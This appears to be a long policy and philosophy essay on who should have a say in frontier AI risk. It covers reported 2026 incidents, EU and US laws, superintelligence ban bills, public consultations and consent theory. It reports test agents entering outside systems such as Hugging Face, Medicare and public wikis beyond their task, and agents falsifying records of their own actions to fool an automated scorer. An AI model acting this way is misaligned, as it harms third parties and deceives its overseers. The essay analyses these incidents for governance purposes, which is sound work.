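The victims had little in common except that they were online and had something the agents might use. Hugging Face might have held answers to the test, Medicare had figures on medicines, and the wikis had pages anyone could edit. Different test questions would have led the agents to different sites.

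OpenAI could have predicted that its test might lead agents to Hugging Face, an obvious place to look for material about AI tests, and could have warned the company or even asked its permission first. Nobody could have known in advance that the teacher's wiki would be affected. If the affected public of a dangerous test includes everyone an escape might reach, as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle requires, it includes nearly everyone who runs a website.

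Standard methods of risk management could easily miss these people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the planning stage determines which stakeholders a company engages with, and that planning normally starts from a system's intended use and likely users. A research model that will never leave the laboratory has no outside users. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. The 2026 incidents suggest that developers should also consider people a model might affect even if it is used only inside the company.

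A rule that gave outsiders a say only at release would have come too late for all of these victims, and the Australians were harmed even though they were far away.

The cases are weak evidence of how large the risk is. OpenAI's 100 notices can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per training run, because they come from an unfinished review of many runs and include organisations that may have lost nothing. All the cases come from two companies that searched their records and published at least part of what they found. If other developers have reported nothing, it may be because their models behaved better or because those developers searched less thoroughly.

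The sample also covers a narrow range of harms. Agents searching for answers leave traces on websites, so the known victims are people with websites. An engineered pathogen would harm a different group, perhaps the old and the sick, and a gradual loss of political influence would not produce a list of victims.

### What 272 experts expected

For harms that have not happened yet, the best available evidence is expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 which risks were most severe, who was most vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

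The study covered 24 risks, from privacy loss to weapons and cyberattacks, and experts rated those they knew about. For each risk, they scored the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor, such as developers and users, and of 14 economic sectors. Scores ran from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Saeri and colleagues counted a score as a consensus if 90% of the experts were within one point of the median.

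The experts rated users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable actors. Affected stakeholders are members of the public, consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions but do not necessarily use AI themselves. Both groups had median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Developers typically scored 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data usually scored 2. Among sectors, information, finance and national security scored highest. Hotels and restaurants, agriculture and the arts typically scored 2 or 3, but the experts did not regard them as safe.

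Saeri and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is "diffuse", spread across users, other affected people and nearly every sector. This supports the view that frontier AI has no host community. It doesn't help much in drawing any other boundary, because "affected stakeholders" includes almost everyone. The experts scored sectors but not countries or income groups, so their answers don't show how an Indonesian fisherman's exposure differs from an American office worker's.

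The study also measured exposure partly by how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. That suits a bank but fits DSEwiki badly, because the wiki did not depend on AI and its only known interaction with OpenAI's agents was the harm itself. A measure based on ordinary dealings with AI may therefore underrate outsiders, much as Goodin's measures of interaction would underrate someone who dies in a pandemic.

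The experts thought that general-purpose AI developers and governments bore the most responsibility for reducing the risks, and gave them median scores of 4 or 5 on most risks. Affected people scored only 2 or 3. One expert argued that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would misplace the blame. The expert is right about blame, but affected people's lack of leverage over frontier AI is also a reason to give them a say, since they lack it largely because nobody has given them any.

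The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, if companies and governments continued their existing practices. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, or 12% with practical and cost-effective safeguards. These are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Their definition of catastrophe is also fairly broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to things like democratic norms. Forecasters in earlier tournaments used a much stricter definition, 800 million deaths, and put the chance by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

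### "Affected persons" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union" but never defines an affected person. The clearest right it gives these people is the right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision that significantly affects them. A job applicant rejected with the help of screening software could use this right, but the moderator of DSEwiki could not, because nobody had used AI to make a decision about the moderator.

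For frontier models, the act relies on the idea of "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if:

- it is specific to the most capable general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- it can spread at scale through the chain of companies and people who use the models.

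The act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

The reference to society as a whole suits diffuse risks, since nobody has to show a particular injury before the developer's duties begin. But the definition ties the risk to Europe, so on its plain wording a harm that fell only on Australians would not be systemic, however many it affected. The most serious harms from a widely used model would probably reach Europe too, so the precautions the act requires for Europeans would also give people elsewhere some protection.

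The act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so it is somewhat unclear how far the act's duties apply to a research model such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. That model nonetheless affected outsiders more than many released models have.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

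- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is lower than the Delphi study's, which requires 20,000 times as many deaths, and lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

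SB 53 does not restrict the 50 people to Californians or Americans. As worded, it would count a risk to 51 people in Australia as much as a risk to 51 people in San Diego. It can also include a loss that hardly anyone notices, because it adds up the damage, and $1 billion spread over everyone alive is about 12 cents each.

The words "single incident", however, narrow the law's coverage. If a model contributed to 20 unrelated accidents that killed 10 people each, no incident would pass the threshold, even though 200 people had died. Like OpenAI's thresholds, the law leaves out political harms such as gradual disempowerment.

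New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use the term "catastrophic risk". The RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and its main duties begin in January 2027.

### Telling the state

All these laws are better at getting information to officials than to victims.

| Law | Computation used in training | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
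| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

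Fortune (2026) gives European reporting deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the worst. These come from a code of practice that adds detail to the act and that OpenAI signed. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit the code's categories of security breach or serious harm. The European Commission nevertheless confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when it arrived. If it arrived before the researchers published their findings, European officials knew about the incident before the public did.

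According to Fortune, no US law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. That is correct for public disclosure, but California law may have required a confidential report to the state. Besides incidents that cause death or injury, California's SB 53 covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. METR found that agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so OpenAI could argue that they were cheating on a test rather than trying to get around the company's controls.

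OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach some time in August, at least 10 days before the email of 10 September. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay, but not the six weeks or more between the breach and its discovery, because such deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. Better monitoring would have helped Australia more than a stricter deadline. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training.

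None of the three laws would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. A report to officials in California, New York or the EU would have met its legal duty, and it would have been up to those officials to pass the news on. Data-protection laws in many countries require organisations to tell people about breaches of their personal data, but that duty usually falls on the organisation that held the data, and Medicare's operator could not have warned anyone about a breach it did not know about. Requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their models enter, in any country, would fill this gap. OpenAI's promises to the Australian inquiry come close to such a requirement, but only for as long as the company chooses to keep them.

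Notification is easier to organise than consent in these cases because once an agent has entered a system, the system's owner can be identified and contacted. But the owner learns about the risk only after it has caused harm.

### Who can refuse

None of these laws gives anyone outside government the power to stop a training run or a release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models that break the rules, and to fine developers that refuse. Europeans can complain to the authorities but cannot force them to act.

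SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on new models, so Californians get information, which is the weakest kind of say. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but that may not deter a company that spends half a million dollars a day searching its own records. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped the ban. Even under the original version, the developer would have judged its own model first, and state lawyers would have decided whether to challenge that judgment.

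Outsiders can still refuse in practice by making their websites harder to enter. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more money and effort on this, partly because criminals could send agents deliberately. The advice is sensible for a national health insurer, but a teacher who runs a chemistry wiki for a class is unlikely to have a security budget. It also leaves outsiders paying to keep out models that they never agreed to let anyone test.

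## All people: the demand for humanity's consent to superintelligence

The owners of the wikis and websites in the 2026 incidents found out about the tests only after agents had used their systems. Some campaigners think developers should have to ask permission first, and should have to ask everyone alive before building superintelligence. They argue that if a technology could kill everyone, no company has the right to take that risk on humanity's behalf. It is much less clear how eight billion people could give or refuse consent.

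### "Did they ask us?"

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, mostly blames governments. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a total dereliction of duty (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He thinks the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop but can't alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Strict regulation could address his complaint without a vote.

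Tristan Harris, co-founder of the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, makes consent the central issue. In a podcast quoted in Daily Maverick, he complained that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". He also claimed that the leaders of the top laboratories expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to accept those odds. Harris did not name the leaders, so the 20% figure is hearsay. But Evan Hubinger, who works on the safety of Anthropic's models, has publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

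Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In October 2025 he said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, but that his institute had asked and people found them unacceptable. FLI had polled only American adults, about 2,000 of them.

Aguirre was speaking at the launch of FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right. The list is unusually broad, but the signatories are self-selected and make up about one in 160,000 people worldwide.

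The statement doesn't define public buy-in. It could mean 60% support in an American poll or a majority in every country, and nobody has the job of deciding when it has been reached. In the FLI press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Hardin (2026) cites a poll as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" buy-in, so the institute apparently considers polls a fair measure of it. Buy-in is also weaker than consent, since people can approve of something without having had the power to stop it. Still, the condition would give the public a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on experts. Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, the ban would stay until most people wanted it lifted.

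### Two bills without a public vote

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Neither proposal would require the public's approval for anything.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Mondaq gave it little chance of progressing, because bills from individual MPs seldom pass without government support.

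ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, has published a full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom by overpowering or getting around its armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Although the campaign speaks of a danger to all humanity, the draft, like the EU's AI Act, defines that danger by its domestic effects. Individuals who deliberately or recklessly try to build such a system could go to prison for life. The draft has no procedure for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to pass another act. The public would at most get information, through requirements that ministers plan how to communicate in an emergency and give Parliament a summary of their plans.

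In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure the EU uses. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A board of AI experts would advise the department, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which mentions no board of ordinary citizens and no vote. Neither the House nor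 the Senate version had become law by November.

Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium on data centres, set out in *Section by Section* (2026), would give host towns more say by letting local people approve or reject construction.

Neither proposed ban includes FLI's demand for public buy-in. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, since people who are not exposed to a risk do not need to consent to it. But a future Parliament or Congress could repeal either ban by an ordinary vote, whatever the public thought. The American bill would also let officials approve models that fell just short of superintelligence, and some of those could endanger people everywhere.

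### A veto for each person

Medical researchers need each volunteer's consent, and other people's consent cannot override a refusal. Applied to superintelligence, this rule would give every person on Earth a veto. If only one person in a billion refused, eight people would stop the project. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and most of them are too young to give legally valid consent. Parents can consent to treatment for a sick child, but that authority probably does not let them accept a risk of the child's death from someone else's business.

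When someone refuses to take part in a study, a researcher can leave that person out. In the villages of Burkina Faso, a household could stop scientists from collecting mosquitoes in its home, but not from releasing mosquitoes outside. Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction, so respecting one person's refusal means stopping the project for everybody.

Unanimity would also rule out much of ordinary life, because every car journey puts strangers in some danger. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who thought that people's rights strictly limit what others may do to them, took up this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He could not accept a ban on every action that might harm someone. But he also saw two problems with letting people impose any risk they liked, provided they compensated whoever got hurt:

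- People would live in fear of harms that might never reach them, and nobody would compensate them for the fear.
- Compensation only restores victims to where they were before. If the risk-taker had needed their agreement first, they could have bargained for a share of the profit.

Both problems apply to frontier AI, and compensation works even less well for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid. A developer could try to pay people beforehand, but if everyone would accept $10,000 in return for a 1% chance of death, this would cost $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. In practice, some people would refuse at any price.

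Nozick thought society sometimes owes compensation to people it stops from taking risks. For example, a person with epilepsy who is banned from driving might never have caused an accident, and the ban leaves them much worse off than everyone else, so the people who gain safety from it should compensate them for the disadvantage. He did not think this applied to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on others without their agreement, because that is not an ordinary activity that people need in order to live normal lives. Training a frontier model isn't one either, so if Russell's comparison is fair, a government that banned superintelligence would owe developers nothing under Nozick's principle. It might still owe something to people who had come to depend on a product the ban removed.

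### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but allows exceptions. In 2003, he proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving may qualify, because drivers endanger one another but can all use the roads, and people who don't drive still get deliveries and ambulances.

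Hansson's test applies to each person separately, whereas Kent added up the risk to everyone in his calculation about the colliders. A calculation like Kent's could justify a project that made Americans much richer and left a farmer in Malawi slightly worse off. The project would fail Hansson's test because the farmer has to gain from the system too.

Frontier AI currently does badly on this test. Developers choose the risk and expect most of the profit, while the farmer has no say in it and may never use the model. Extinction would kill developers too, so they are not protecting themselves at others' expense. A developer could make the exchange fairer by giving poor countries free access to any medicines its models helped discover. This would have to be a firm commitment, because hoping that benefits will eventually spread doesn't make the system fair to people who die before that happens.

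The test is more practical than a universal veto, but it is a substitute for consent, because a panel of philosophers could apply it without asking the farmer anything. Someone also has to judge what counts as an advantage, and people disagree about that. One person might gladly accept a 1% risk of death for a good chance of living to 120, and another might refuse.

### Consent that people would give

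Some philosophers justify a decision by arguing that reasonable people would have agreed to it under fair conditions. Doctors reason similarly when they treat an unconscious patient, assuming the patient would want to live. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning in politics, pointing out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The doctor's assumption is acceptable because the patient cannot answer and delay could be fatal, but most of the adults whom superintelligence would put at risk could answer if asked.

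The method's answer also tends to depend on what its user assumes about the imagined person. Someone who wants to maximise their expected years of life may accept an enormous risk in return for a cure for ageing, while someone who mainly wants to see their children grow up safely may refuse even a small one. A developer could describe the first person and a campaigner the second, and each could then claim that humanity agrees with them. Hypothetical consent is more useful for showing what nobody would accept, such as a risk imposed secretly for a trivial benefit.

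### When most people agree

A majority vote avoids the universal veto but binds the people who lose. In the seventeenth century, John Locke defended majority rule by arguing that people who form a political community agree to be bound by its majority, because otherwise the community could hardly act. The world's people have never formed such a community. If 60% of them approved a training run, the other 3.2 billion would face the risk because other people, many of them in other countries, had accepted it. Even with 99% approval, about 80 million people would have refused.

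People usually accept losing a vote because they may win a later one, which is part of Miller's case for stable electorates. That reason fails if the decision might leave nobody alive to vote again. Requiring approval from two-thirds of voters, or from a majority in every region of the world, would reduce the number of people overruled. It would also let a smaller group block the project, which is easier to defend when a mistaken approval could not be undone.

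No workable procedure can therefore obtain everyone's consent in the medical sense. The demand makes more sense as a call for a body that represents everyone and has the power to refuse. Harris's complaint would be much weaker if such a body existed and had said yes, even though some people had voted no.

### Polls and assemblies

Opinion researchers and companies have already asked many people about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, runs public consultations on AI and worked with Anthropic to let Americans write principles for a model. The Global Assembly of 2021 dealt with climate change rather than AI, but it came closer than these efforts to representing all the world's people.

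| Exercise | Who took part | What they were asked about | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI poll, 2025 | About 2,000 US adults | Whether and how companies should develop superhuman AI | Not binding |
| Pew Research Center survey, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Whether AI in daily life makes them concerned or excited | Not binding |
| OpenAI and CIP, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which risks from AI matter most | Advice to OpenAI |
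| CIP's Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people a round, from dozens of countries | Hopes, fears and expectations about AI | Not binding |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | What Europe should do about AI | Recommendations |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people chosen by lot worldwide | How to deal with climate change fairly | Declaration at UN climate talks |

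None of these exercises asked people whether they accepted the risk of a particular training run or release. The FLI poll came closest. It found that only 5% of Americans favour the status quo of fast, unregulated development (Enterprise AI World, *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*), and that 64% think superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never be built (discussion under plex's 2025 forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*). The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence after a convincing safety case and people who would never accept it, so the poll cannot show how much public support there would be if scientists one day judged it safe.

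The wording of the question also affects the answer. The phrase "proven safe" encourages people to agree, because few want unsafe technology. If a developer commissioned a poll on whether companies should delay a possible cure for cancer, the answers would probably be much less cautious. Voters would also need some idea of the size of the risk, which experts disagree about. Steven Boykey Sidley, who wrote the Daily Maverick column, wants to put AI to a vote but admits he has no idea what question to put on the ballot.

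Opinions differ between countries too. Across the 25 countries in the Pew survey, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. An American poll is therefore a poor guide to what humanity thinks. The Pew survey did not include China. CIP's dialogues reach more countries, but they take place online, and more than two billion people do not use the internet.

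An assembly gives its members time to learn, which partly addresses the problem of uninformed answers. The organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 points on a map, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen, and local organisations recruited people near each point. This is a good way to look for the affected public of a diffuse risk, because it ignores national borders and doesn't wait for people to volunteer. But 100 members are too few to represent everyone. If the organisers drew members purely at random, a group of 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, would have a 37% chance of getting no seat. With 1,000 members, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

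On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, the consultations that fed into a decision were only advisory (level 1), and the polls were not part of any decision process. To reach level 3, a developer or government would have to promise in advance to obey the result. For example, it could promise not to start a training run above a set level of danger unless a world assembly approved it. But an assembly of Californians could also reach level 3 while deciding for everyone else.

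Even a binding assembly could not consent on behalf of people outside it. If 70% of a large, well-chosen sample accepted a risk, that would be strong evidence that most people accept it but more than two billion do not.

### Elected governments

Many people would say that humanity does not need a new institution, because elected governments already decide on their citizens' behalf. Governments approve new vaccines and warships without holding a referendum on each one. They can read classified evidence and change a policy that goes wrong, and voters can remove them. On this view, a government that allowed a training run would do so with the consent of the people who elected it.

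The American elections of November 2026 give this view some support. Voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress and, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original backers of the ban, wants it at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

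The same elections show how loosely votes control AI policy. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly, yet AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the result. Voters who cared more about prices had to use the same vote for both issues. President Trump can also veto a ban. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat supported the ban, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and about 31 more in the House.

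Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. He seems to have meant AI in general, so the remark is weak evidence that he wants machines more capable than people. But if an election is enough for consent, Americans have consented to his policy whatever he meant, including those who told pollsters they wanted the opposite.

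The election also could not authorise a risk to the people who live outside the United States, about 96% of the world's population. Governments have often endangered foreigners without asking them, above all with nuclear weapons, but this shows only that powerful states have been able to do it. Elected governments have a fair claim to refuse a risk on behalf of their own citizens and a weaker but plausible claim to accept one, but they have no claim to accept one on behalf of other countries' citizens.

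### What refusal would cost people alive now

A ban would also affect everyone, because superintelligence might cure diseases or slow ageing, and about 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise the danger, argued in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence that developing it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

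His simplest calculation counts only people who are already alive and looks only at how long they will live. Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well and people stop ageing, suppose they could expect another 1,400 years, which is roughly how long someone would last if they kept the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With p as the chance of disaster, going ahead gives a longer expected life when

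1,400 × (1 − p) > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97%.

In Bostrom's model, waiting can save more life than it loses if research is making superintelligence safer, so he does not conclude that companies should go ahead today whatever the risk. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. That pause would be a natural time to ask the public for consent, but it would come too late to address any danger from the training itself.

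The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence instead added 10 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would vary a great deal with age:

| Years of life left | Years left if it goes well | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 67% |
| 40 | 50 | 20% |
| 70 | 80 | 12.5% |

At a 15% risk, the average person and the old person would gain from going ahead, and the child with 70 years left would lose. Only the first two would normally have a vote. An assembly that took this conflict seriously would need someone to represent children, who have the most years to lose of anyone alive.

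The comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon who thinks an operation is clearly the best choice still has no right to perform it on someone who would rather live the years they have without it. Bostrom's model gives people a strong reason to consider accepting superintelligence, especially if they are old or ill, but it doesn't entitle those who would accept to decide for those who would not.

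People who want superintelligence could also complain that a ban was imposed without their consent. Someone dying of motor neurone disease might accept the risk of superintelligence, and a ban would stop the companies that could have helped. On Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, this patient has as good a claim to a say in the ban as anyone has in the training run. The patient's interest would carry little weight under ControlAI's draft, because a developer could not use intended benefits "of any kind" as a defence in court.

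The two complaints are not quite equal. The ban would leave the patient with a disease they already had, while a failed attempt at superintelligence would kill people who were otherwise healthy. Most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, though the difference would mean little to the patient. The strength of the patient's complaint also depends on how many cures need superintelligence. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban would leave developers free to build other AI. If narrower systems could find most of the same drugs a few years later, a ban would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's model suggests. Otherwise, its supporters would have to accept that they were asking sick people to give up their best chance of a cure.

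Opponents have practical objections too. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Mindplex, calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. Others fear that a country that stopped to ask its citizens would fall behind one that did not. These objections are stronger against a national ban than against an international agreement, which both bills would direct their governments to seek.

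### Could a majority approve too much?

Voters could also approve a training run that they should reject. Developers have the money for a long campaign, and the benefits they promise are easier to picture than an extinction that has never happened. If a run had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 55% vote in favour would not make it safe. People who mainly want to prevent extinction might therefore prefer a permanent ban or a cautious expert body to any form of public vote.

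Experts can make mistakes too, as the Brookhaven physicists did when they described a weak limit as comfortable, and many AI experts work for the companies that want approval. FLI's statement guards against errors by either group by requiring agreement from both scientists and the public. If each group wrongly approved one dangerous project in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in 25. In practice, both would rely on evidence from the developer, so a misleading safety report could fool both. Requiring two approvals would also block more safe projects. If each group wrongly refused one safe project in five, again independently, 36% of safe projects would be blocked.

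That drawback is easier to accept for superintelligence than for most technologies, because people can reconsider a refusal. Those who died in the meantime would not get that chance, but the possibility of reconsidering is still a good reason to make the public's refusal binding without treating its approval as sufficient.

A refusal would also have to apply in countries that never agreed to it. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it. This might well be the fastest way to reduce the danger, but a few governments would be refusing on behalf of everyone, including the sick and the poor in countries outside the coalition, who would not have been asked about the refusal either.

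## Users and future people

Users are the only people whom AI companies routinely ask to agree to anything. Customers have to accept the company's terms of service before opening an account with ChatGPT or Claude. Nobody can ask people not yet born for their agreement, although they may have to live with what today's developers build.

### What clicking "agree" covers

Terms of service are a contract between a company and its customer. They usually set out what the customer may do with the product, what the company may do with the customer's data, and how far the company is liable if something goes wrong. People can refuse the terms by not opening an account, though this is harder for someone whose employer has adopted the product.

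The contract covers only the people who sign it. *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (Green, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose driver signs forms that protect the manufacturer, while a pedestrian hit by the car has signed nothing. Green calls the missing agreement societal informed consent. The pedestrian can still sue, because a contract doesn't normally take away the rights of people outside it, but a lawsuit can offer compensation only after the injury and doesn't give the pedestrian a say beforehand.

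Users are also bystanders to most of what developers do. Someone who accepts OpenAI's terms to use today's ChatGPT has not agreed to the training run for its successor or to anything Anthropic does, and would remain exposed to the effects of both after closing the account.

An AI developer could ask its users about more than its terms, but it could also promise them a binding vote and set the turnout threshold so high that it never had to obey one. From 2009 to 2012, Facebook promised to obey a user vote on its rules if at least 30% of users took part. In the last vote, about 88% of some 670,000 voters opposed changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if 300 million had voted, and the company made the changes anyway.

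### Agreeing to something that will change

Even when users accept an AI system's terms, their agreement may not amount to informed consent. In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), Etye Steinberg argues that users cannot give informed consent to AI systems that change how they work over time, because they cannot know what such a system will later do. Steinberg calls this the problem of radical ignorance.

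Steinberg then points out that people face radical ignorance in other settings and still seem able to consent. A drug trial may be an example. Volunteers may not know what side effects the researchers will discover, but an ethics committee has reviewed the trial, doctors watch for harm, and volunteers can leave. He argues that consent can be valid without being fully informed if institutions protect people's autonomy in the right ways.

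This is a good answer for users if the institutions exist. An outside body could review major changes to a model, and the developer could ask users to agree again after each one. Users may still find it difficult to leave. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?*, which is about personal data, warns that people may be unable to meaningfully withdraw their consent once an AI company has used their data.

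Steinberg's answer is much weaker for bystanders because good institutions can make up for gaps in what a person knew when agreeing, but not for the lack of any agreement.

### The comparison with medical research

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, data governance researcher Linnet Taylor compares AI development with experiments on human beings. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set rules for research on people after the Nazi medical experiments. The Belmont Report of 1979 did the same in the United States after a public outcry over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed men with syphilis for four decades. Taylor argues that technology companies now experiment on whole populations without comparable checks.

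Her examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and families who live rent-free in return for taking part in a permanent marketing experiment. She regards generative AI as an extreme case, because companies release it and then observe what happens. In her view, regulators can no longer assume that an experiment affects only "a single, visible group of people".

The comparison with medical research works best for users, whom companies observe to improve their products, and less well for people who don't use them. US research rules define a human subject as, roughly, a living person whom a researcher studies through direct contact or identifiable private information. Someone who died in a pandemic that a model helped to cause would not fit this definition, because the developer had never studied them. If a government extended the medical rules to AI, it would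 protect users but leave out most of the people at risk.

Since 1996, US regulations have allowed medical researchers to test emergency treatments on some patients who cannot give consent, such as those unconscious after a cardiac arrest. An independent committee must approve the trial, and the researchers must consult the communities the patients will come from and publicise their plans. The treatment must also offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit.

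This suits frontier AI better than a consent form does, because it relies on review and consultation when individual agreement is impossible. But unlike a hospital, which knows roughly where its patients will come from, a developer does not know where the people it harmed would be. The developer would also struggle to show that people who will never use its model would benefit at all from the risk.

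### Risk without access

In 2026 the strongest models widened the gap between users and people at risk. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to around 50 organisations when it announced the model in April, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). The model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and built two complete attacks. One targeted a web browser, and the other could run an attacker's code remotely on computers using FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers.

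People who use that browser had a stake in the decision to develop Mythos, whether or not they had heard of it. They could benefit without access to Mythos, because once the browser's maker repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But attackers can study a repair to work out what the flaw was, so a hospital that can't update its old machines may be in more danger than before.

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra raise the same problem. The testers with full access to its cyber abilities include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Fortune, 2026). People outside the group therefore can't find out whether their electricity company belongs to it.

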